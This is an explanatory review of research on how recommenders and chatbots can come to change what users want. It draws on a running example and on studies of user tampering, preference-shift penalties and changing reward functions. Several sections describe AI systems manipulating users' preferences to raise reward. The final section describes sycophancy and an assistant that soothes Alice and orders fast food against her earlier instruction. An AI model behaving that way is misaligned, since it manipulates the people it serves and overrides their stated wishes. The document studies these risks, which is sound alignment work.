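Saying that the feed changed what Mara wants means comparing her preferences with what they could otherwise have been, and the size of the change depends on the comparison. Suppose her wish to diet, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2 in January and is 7 in July. Suppose also that it would have reached 4 without the app, because two of her friends started dieting, and 5 with a feed of randomly chosen videos. The change is then 5 points compared with January, 3 compared with life without the app, and 2 compared with the random feed.

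Her earlier self is the easiest baseline to get, because it takes only a survey at sign-up. But an observer who uses it alone will also attribute to the app the effects of everything else that happened in those six months, including her friends' influence. Using it also means treating her January preferences as the standard, although people often have good reasons to change their preferences.

Comparing Mara's preferences with those she would have without the app is closer to what most people mean by the app's influence. Nobody can observe her both with and without it, so researchers have to assign some people at random to stay off and compare the groups. This gives an average effect, which can hide differences between people. If the app raised half its users' interest in dieting by 3 points and lowered the other half's by 3, the average effect would be zero. Staying off the app also differs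 from living in a world without it, since Mara's friends would still be using it and talking about what they saw.

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed building this baseline into the recommender. As Ashton and Franklin describe the proposal, the system would serve the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. It would then gain nothing by changing her preferences, because the changed ones wouldn't count. Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome such changes. If Mara had discovered running through the app and loved it, the system would keep showing her what she would have wanted if she had never started running.

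A random feed changes only how the system selects videos, so comparing it with a personalised feed isolates the effect of personalised ranking. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in a 2022 simulation to define "natural" preference change, and real users in a field experiment in India received a random feed. But random selection isn't neutral, because if a third of the videos on a platform promote diets, a random feed will promote diets too. It is also hard to see why the preferences a person forms by watching random videos should be more her own than those she forms by watching videos she likes.

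Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open because the right one depends on the setting. They suggest that a human tutor might be the fair comparison for educational software. They would limit how far and how fast a system moves people from the baseline. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. If Mara had already been heading towards an eating disorder, a feed that drew her away would count as a large influence, and a strict limit would forbid it.

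### Persistence after the exposure ends

Some wants last only as long as something keeps prompting them. If Mara deleted the app and her interest in dieting faded within two weeks, the clips had probably been sustaining it. If she still wanted to diet a year later, her preference had changed in a way that no longer depended on the clips.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people who were paid to use phone apps less would keep using them less after the payments stopped. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install software that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control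 group, a drop of 39%. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the following three weeks, about a fifth of the original effect.

The economists interpret this as habit formation, in which using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. Participants foresaw the habit and predicted their later use fairly accurately, but they hardly acted on that knowledge. Those who learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down had a reason to start early, but they reduced their use beforehand by only about 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who take full account of habits. Someone who inferred their expectations from their behaviour would have concluded that they didn't foresee the habit.

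Persistence helps distinguish a lasting preference from a passing response, but it doesn't show whether that preference is authentic. A love of music that outlasts the piano lessons and a conviction that outlasts indoctrination would both pass a test of persistence. In a later brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that habits can reflect learning or investment that benefits people. A want can also last because a false belief lasts. If Mara still believes an invented statistic a year later, she may still want the diet even though her tastes haven't changed. A want that fades quickly can still do harm, for example if it leads someone to fast for a week.

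### Endorsement after disclosure

One test, based on Christman's account of autonomy, is to tell people how a want arose and see whether they still accept it. An experimenter could show some users how the feed selected their diet clips, then measure how much they still want to diet. Talking about the app might itself change their minds, so a second group should get an equally long explanation of something irrelevant, such as how the app compresses video. If more people in the informed group no longer wanted to diet, their want had partly depended on not knowing where it came from.

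Giving up the diet would not prove that Mara's want was inauthentic. She might drop a diet that suits her because she is angry at the company. If she keeps it, the feed may have changed her so thoroughly that the explanation doesn't bother her.

Kanwal and Tran's standard of "reflective endorsement" judges a course of influence by the preferences a person has at the end of it. The system does badly if, looking back, the person would have preferred another readily available course. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the person is asked. Mara might regret the diet after six months but be glad of it after two years, so they mention the option of requiring endorsement over a longer period.

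Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people in advance whether they are comfortable with a change in their preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. If a recommender could predict that a series of clips would make Mara want to diet, it could ask whether she was comfortable with that, and she would answer before the clips had changed her. But the platform would have to predict changes in preference, which researchers find hard to measure even afterwards, and Mara would have to judge a way of life she had never tried.

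Their other suggestion is less demanding and close to Brown's. The system could tell a user what it has inferred about her, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s. If she rejected the inference, the system would treat her viewings of them as an anomaly instead of a new taste.

Disclosure would not necessarily end manipulation either. Ashton and Franklin follow the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar in rejecting the view that manipulation must be hidden, so on their view an influence can manipulate Mara even if she fully understands it.

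### Meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone "won't cut it" and that all solutions to preference manipulation need information about meta-preferences. Suppose the app raised the wish to diet from 2 to 7 in both Mara and another user, Ines, and both still want to diet a year later. Ines joined hoping that the videos would motivate her. Mara joined for recipes and wishes she thought about food less. Comparing each woman with a baseline and checking whether the change persists would give the same result for both, although only Ines welcomes the change.

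They sort likes and dislikes by what people think of having them:

| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to feel this way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Wishes to feel otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A viewer who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself has a guilty hatred. Ashton and Franklin separate these from wishes about the future, because a person can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, since he feels he is missing out. A recommender that showed him only what he already likes would cause no unwanted change, but it would help keep him in a state he would rather leave. Mara might have a similar complaint if she wanted to become interested in politics and the feed never showed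 her any because she had shown no sign of interest.

Franklin and colleagues also argue against trying to avoid meta-preferences by asking what a person would want under ideal conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. Whoever chooses those conditions is already deciding which of the person's states of mind should have authority. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so they would choose different conditions.

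The case is persuasive for separating welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but weaker as a claim about every kind of distortion. If a clip misreported a medical trial, a researcher can correct the error and see whether Mara still wants the diet, without asking how she feels about wanting it. A want can also fail Christman's conditions even if the person welcomes it.

Meta-preferences can also change under influence. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender made to respect meta-preferences could instead aim to change them, and then "legitimately" change the person's ordinary preferences. They say it is unknown how easily a system could do this, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. They argue that a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change even that.

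A partial remedy is to record meta-preferences before and after people use a system, and to do the same with a comparison group that doesn't use it. If users came to approve of dieting much faster than the comparison group did, the feed probably helped produce their approval. Researchers would then know that Mara's approval in July is weak evidence in the feed's favour. They still wouldn't know whether to trust her January answer instead, because she may have learned since then that her earlier attitude was mistaken. Any further attitude used to choose between the two answers could be questioned in the same way, which is the regress that Watson raised against Frankfurt.

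### Asking people about their feeds and apps

Several large studies have compared what people use with what they say they want, or with what they will pay to avoid. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues made such a comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 recruited users, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The second set reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, without the ranking.

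That comparison can't show by itself whether the ranking gives people what they want. If the ranking selects angrier posts, users might also pick angrier posts if they chose one by one. Milli and colleagues therefore mixed the two sets in random order and asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is a very small difference. But they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking on. Anyone who measured preference by time spent would therefore have concluded that users preferred the ranked feed, including its political posts.

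The researchers also used the answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten posts each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may endorse their taste for such attacks, in which case asking them what they want to see won't remove it.

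The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged posts in a survey instead of scrolling past them. Twitter's ranking also influenced the chronological set, since it affects which accounts people discover and follow. The study measures a mismatch between a feed and its users' stated wants at one moment, but does not show that the feed had changed those wants.

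Allcott and colleagues also tested whether people would restrict their own future choices, which is a stronger sign of a meta-preference. In a second part of their experiment, a randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not immediately override them. Nobody was paid to set a limit, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. A person whose only preference was the one she acted on each evening would have no reason to pay for a tool that limited her use.

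The economists then used a model to estimate what would happen if people had no self-control problems, meaning that they never used the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is larger than the 22 minutes because less use today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay and how demand responds to price. People also differed greatly. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

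The sample was not representative of American adults, though reweighting it to match the population increased the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be on an ordinary phone. The data come from the early months of the pandemic, before short videos took up as much of social media as they do now.

The 31% is the share of app use that is inauthentic only if people's plans are always a better guide to what they want than their scrolling is, and plans can be wrong too. If Mara has had a bad day, an extra half hour of videos may be what she needs, whatever she decided that morning. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations. And people who overuse the apps may still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across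 American social media users, compared with estimated benefits of $50 billion to more than $300 billion from individual platforms.

Those estimates of benefit rest on what people would demand to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if everyone else leaves too. They surveyed more than 1,000 students at American colleges in 2023 and used a procedure that gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. Students put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations: alone, after the other participating students at their university had been asked to leave for payment, and as part of a joint departure that included everyone taking part. The average answers of current users were:

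| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the others had been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would pay for everyone on their campus to leave the platform together. A student can hold this preference and still demand $55 to quit TikTok alone. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and staying off while everyone else uses it is $55 worse, then staying off alone is worth −$79. Using it is therefore the better of her two options. Students who used a platform they would rather live without most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. In *Product market traps in social media*, a summary of the research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues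 (2026) report that students, including those who don't use TikTok, would pay an average of $43 for a campus without it.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, students still wanted those to exist, which suggests that they weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at phones. Students also seem to have taken the joint departure seriously, even though it would happen only if two-thirds of the students at their university joined. The Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to leave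 a platform may like it less than others do.

The result undermines the inference that people who use a platform benefit from it. It is less clear evidence of inauthentic preferences, because Bursztyn and colleagues show that such traps can catch fully rational people who have self-control. At a concert, each spectator may truly want to stand because those in front are standing, while wishing that everyone would sit. Some of the students' fear may still be mistaken, since the researchers allow that the exclusion students expect might be real or might be a misperception. Telling students accurately what their friends do on the platform would help to show which it is.

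### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) set out four conditions that must all hold: (1) someone markets or uses an AI system; (2) the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; (3) the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have; and (4) the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators need a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, but they need not prove intent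 or wait for the harm to occur. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. *Recital 29* of the Act adds that lawful and common commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The legal test therefore compares people's behaviour with what they would have decided without the technique, rather than assessing whether a preference is authentic. The guidelines count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a way of impairing their decisions, but a changed preference alone is not enough. The ban would not apply if the app only led Mara to admire thin people, but it might if deceptive clips from an AI system led her into a dangerous fast.

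## Why a system trained to satisfy people may change what they want

Mara's feed could change her tastes without anyone at the platform intending it. Suppose she finishes 40% of the recipe clips she sees and, at first, only 20% of the diet clips, but after twenty diet clips she becomes keen on dieting and finishes 60% of them. Over the next 100 clips, a feed of recipes would get 40 finished views. A feed of diet clips would get 52, with 4 from the first twenty clips and 48 from the other eighty. If engineers train the system to maximise finished views over all 100 clips, changing what Mara wants produces the higher score. Over 30 clips, the recipe feed would score higher, by 12 to 10, and over 40 the two feeds would tie.

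When researchers say a system has an incentive to change what people want, they mean only that doing so would increase the reward it is trained to maximise. The incentive exists when the system's choices affect what people want, some wants bring in more reward than others, and training counts reward over a long enough period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some wants bring in more reward. More content exists for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Stuart Russell has added that a recommender can increase its reward by making its users' preferences more predictable.

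Recommenders have traditionally been designed to optimize for the user's next reaction. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions, so later reactions count too. The number of steps that count is called the horizon. YouTube, Meta and other companies have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

### Early models of the incentive

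In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. As with the recommenders that Ashton and Franklin describe, its accuracy can rise if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. Krueger and colleagues call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift" when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it.

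They also distinguish three claims that are easily confused. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learning program if the program would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training. The program pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Engineers can hide an incentive that is present, for instance by scoring the program only on immediate results.

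A small test shows how easily this hiding can fail. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. If training counts only the current round, the program should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. A second version of the test added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the programs often cooperated. Copies that happened to cooperate had better scores when they were compared, so selection favoured them, even though each copy's own training still counted only the current round.

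The researchers then simulated a news site in which putting an article at the top raised the reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top articles came back less often. Any recommender would have changed its users somewhat under these rules. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker ones could not find the strategy of changing users' interests. To counter this, the researchers rotated the copies among separate groups of users so that no copy benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

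*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) extends the question to reinforcement learning. It starts from a point Brown also makes, that the same clicks can come from different interests. Those interests don't appear in the data, but they affect future clicks, and recommendations can change them. The paper uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender increasing its reward by changing users' interests.

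In their simulation, a recommender shows each user thirty articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strongly left to strongly right. The strong left user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan. Some studies of social media have reported this effect, which they deliberately simplified for the simulation. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

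With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then turned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than before. The arithmetic is the same as in Mara's case. If ten right-wing articles raised the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%, the most the simulation allows, thirty recommendations, including those ten, would bring 16 clicks on average, compared with 12 if all thirty were left-wing. The recommender tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

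Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test for user tampering. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A simulation can include both worlds. They chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, because a more realistic method might have settled on a harmless strategy and hidden the incentive. Their result therefore shows the best strategy in their simulated world, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a commercial system would find that strategy.

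### Penalising changes in preference

A platform that wants to discourage such changes has to predict them first. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues does this with a model of the user. At each step the user sees a list of items and picks one. The model represents the user's preferences u and each item x as lists of numbers, and calculates engagement as their product:

engagement = u · x

The product is high when a user's preferences and an item point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Users are more likely to pick items with higher engagement, but their choices are partly random.

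A platform's logs record the lists users saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer a user's preferences from their history, so that the inferred preferences would predict the user's next pick. They could then run the network forward with a different recommender to forecast how that recommender would change people's preferences before anyone used it. The method requires an assumption about how people choose given their preferences, but not a theory of how those preferences change.

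A forecast does not show whether a change is bad. The researchers avoid defining bad changes and instead name a few "safe" ones, then measure how far a recommender departs from them. One safe course is that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other is that they develop as they would with randomly chosen items, a baseline with problems of its own. For the items a user picks, the departure is:

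distance = sum over all steps of (engagement by actual preferences − engagement by safe preferences)

If Mara picks a diet clip worth 0.9 to her now but only 0.1 by her January preferences, the clip adds 0.8 to the measure. The measure rises when people are served things they would have valued little had their preferences not changed, but a change in preferences alone does not raise it.

To penalise this distance, the researchers trained recommenders on the sum of three scores for the same picks: engagement by the user's current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by those she would have had with a random feed. They gave the three equal weight. They then compared recommenders with and without the penalty in a simulation, training some to maximise reward over a long horizon and others to maximise only the immediate reward. These are the totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

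| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate reward, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced the most engaged users, but the items they picked had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. Anyone who looked only at engagement would have chosen this recommender. Training on immediate rewards changed users in the same direction but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender served initial preferences far better, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this drop of about 30% as "slightly lower engagement", but a company that depends on engagement might consider it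 large.

The penalised system scored higher by users' initial preferences than by their current ones, because its training target gave two-thirds of the weight to preferences that the user might no longer have. The researchers acknowledge that staying close to initial preferences is a crude standard, and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

The researchers designed this simulation so that a recommender could increase its reward by changing users' preferences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all users near the same point. They made users choose more consistently at two other points, so moving users there increased the reward a recommender could get. The simulated users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. The paper states that not all real settings will have these properties.

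A real platform would have to calculate the penalty from inferred preferences, since it can't observe the true ones. When the researchers worked under the same restriction, training with the penalty still worked, and the measure still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But the estimates were too optimistic. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had an estimated score of 1.28 by initial preferences, compared with a true score of −0.08, and 2.05 by random-feed preferences, compared with −1.09. An auditor with the same tools would have picked the right recommender but underestimated how much the other one had changed people.

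### Removing the incentive

Penalizing a system for changing people's preferences requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to avoid that decision by training systems so that they gain nothing from changing preferences in any direction. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and gives a person's political beliefs as an example.

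Their method separates the ways an action can lead to reward and gives no credit for reward gained by changing something delicate. To calculate the credit, the engineers work out how the delicate thing would have developed after some default action, then score the real action as if the delicate thing had developed that way.

Suppose the default is to show Mara a recipe, which she watches for three minutes today, and she then watches for 20 minutes next week. If she is shown a diet clip instead, she watches for only one minute today, but the clip strengthens her interest in dieting, so she watches for 30 minutes next week. Under ordinary long-horizon training, the diet clip scores higher, by 31 minutes to 23. The path-specific objective credits the diet clip with its one minute today plus the 20 minutes she would watch next week with the tastes she would have had after the recipe. The recipe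 then scores higher, by 23 minutes to 21.

The system may still change her. If the diet clip held her for five minutes today, it would win by 25 to 23, and her interest in dieting would grow as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition that the delicate part of the world should be "stable", meaning that influence is unlikely to harm it when the system has no incentive to exert that influence. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions, but they say that proving stability is an open problem. The method also needs a causal model of how tastes change, because experiments cannot identify these separate effects beyond a single step.

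Krueger and colleagues support the general aim, and they distinguish a system that has no incentive to change preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. The first would leave people to change their preferences for their own reasons, while the second would resist any change, even one that came from a good argument.

### A model with changing reward functions

All these proposals treat some of a person's preferences as the proper standard and others as the product of interference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what justifies that choice. They extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning, in which actions move the world from one state to another and a single fixed function assigns a reward to each step. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process,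 or DR-MDP, the function can change. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as judged by the person in cognitive state θ

A cognitive state is everything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs, moods and preferences, so the model does not separate a change of taste from a change of belief. It adds the possibility that one event has several values, depending on which version of the person judges it. When no course of action is best by every version's standard, the situation is called "normatively ambiguous".

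Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self whenever the system leaves him alone. The two versions of Bob judge the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

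Suppose that training maximises "real-time reward", in which the Bob of each moment judges what happens at that moment. This is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over time, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. Bob starts as his old self, so the first dose of conspiracy theories scores −100. After that he likes them, and each further dose scores 100. The best course depends on the horizon:

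| Steps that count | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Over three or more steps, the system with the highest reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Judged by his original preferences, three steps of this are worth −300.

A theorem in the paper generalises the example. It covers cases with a finite number of states, two cognitive states and no chance events, where a particular action in some reachable situation changes the person for good. (Bob can change back, so he falls outside the theorem, but the reasoning is the same.) Let θ₀ be the person's original state, θ₁ the influenced state, s₀ the starting situation and s₁ the situation just after the influence. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. Suppose that for some policy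 π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and some positive number ε:

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. In words, if a changed person can be made to yield more reward per step than the original person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing them.

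The proof works because reaching the moment of influence takes a fixed number of steps, which limits the initial loss. After that, the advantage of influence grows by roughly ε or more with every step, so over a long enough horizon it exceeds the loss. In Bob's case, influencing him scores 110 points less than leaving him alone at the first step and 90 points more at every later step, so the loss is recovered at the third step.

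The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad. Someone who learns to read gets more from books afterwards, so a system that maximised real-time reward would have an incentive to teach her. The theorem also assumes that a point of reward means the same before and after a person's preferences change. A defender of real-time reward could accept this assumption and conclude that Bob is better off if conspiracy theories really give him ten times as much reward now as peace and quiet gave him before.

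The paper replies that such comparisons between versions of a person are contested, and gives an example where real-time reward produces an odd result even if the comparison is allowed. A person in state θ₀ values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In state θ₁ she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states she would rather be left alone. But influence puts her in θ₁, where both values are higher, so a system that overrides her preference by influencing her twice and then stopping earns 45 over three steps, compared with 15 for leaving her alone throughout.

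### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Influencing people increases a system's reward later, so an obvious remedy is to train the system only on short-term reward. This prevents some kinds of influence. Training that counts only three steps can't produce a strategy that takes ten steps to work, and even a strategy that works within three steps may not gain enough reward in that time to make up for the reward it sacrifices.

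But training with a short horizon also fails to account for delayed harm. A system trained on the next click learns to show misleading headlines, even though they make readers trust the site less over time. A system trained over a longer period may learn to avoid them. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The same change could also reward slower strategies, such as encouraging habits that bring people back every day.

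Influence can be worthwhile at medium horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one of their worked cases, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps, and inaction is the best policy for all others. An engineer who shortened the horizon from twenty steps to ten for safety would therefore give the system an incentive to influence people.

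It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. YouTube's recommender was trained on watch time over a whole session. Such a system may choose one video at a time, but its target depends on what the user and the system do afterwards, so it can still learn the effects of sequences of videos. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning to count only the current round in their prisoner's dilemma, but in three of five runs the program still chose the move with the delayed benefit 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the higher reward from having cooperated the round before.

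### Eight objectives and their failures

Changing the horizon doesn't settle which version of the person should judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers on a set of small examples. Besides Bob's case, they use one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't writing. His AI assistant could get him to, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

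The table shows what the best policy under each objective does to Bob and Derek. Bob starts as his old self and has at least three steps ahead of him.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist? | Derek becomes a poet? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No | Rewards changing people into versions that give higher scores |
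| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Can lock in early wants or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | No | No | Often permits little except inaction |
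| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No | Yes | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version, which someone selects as correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to make the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | No | Often permits only inaction |

A system that optimizes initial reward can change a person's original wants by satisfying them, which is perhaps the least expected failure. Satisfying Derek's original want means making him a poet, but once he is a poet he no longer has that want. The system would keep encouraging him to write because his earlier self wanted poems, even at a real-time reward of −10 per step. Initial reward can also preserve a bad starting point. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, its best policy would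 be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovered. Retraining the system on his latest preferences would not help if he kept asking for more of the same.

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. Its name combines "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about judges it at least as good as inaction:

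expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system should pick one that can't be swapped for another passing policy that is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest. This ensures that no version is worse off than if the system did nothing. A tutor could change a student's interests, for example, if the student would approve both before and after the lessons. But a single version's objection is enough to block a change, and in Bob's case the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

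A better formula can't settle every case either. The paper gives a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

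One could reply that the model leaves out the relevant difference, perhaps that Diana's energised self is better informed or that she had hoped to exercise more. The paper agrees that the model can't directly express meta-preferences, but doubts that anyone could elicit and encode every such difference for a system that handles millions of situations. This practical doubt doesn't show that there is no right answer for Bob or Diana, but it is a reason not to look for one objective to build into every recommender and chatbot. The paper still ends mildly hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

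### Chatbots trained on approval

The same incentive can arise when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings. Krueger and colleagues noted in 2020 that any system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard way of training chatbots to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to affect them. Unless developers take precautions, training may favour flattery, an air of authority or the omission of inconvenient facts. On this view, sycophancy is an early and mild example of the problem.

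The comparison is loose. The paper also lists the same training method as an example of the myopic objective, and its argument rests on the structure of the training, not on an experiment with a language model. It also matters whose judgement the chatbot affects. A paid rater who compares two answers and moves on may be swayed for a minute, and her ratings train the chatbot to please on first reading. For training to reward a lasting change in Mara's wants, her later ratings would have to count in favour of the earlier replies that changed her. That could happen if a developer trained a chatbot on users' ratings over long conversations or on whether they came back the next week.

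In the paper's example, a woman named Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore reassures her and orders the fast food, and in the end she really is satisfied. Training on her initial preferences would avoid this outcome but could cause harm elsewhere. A therapy chatbot trained that way would encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

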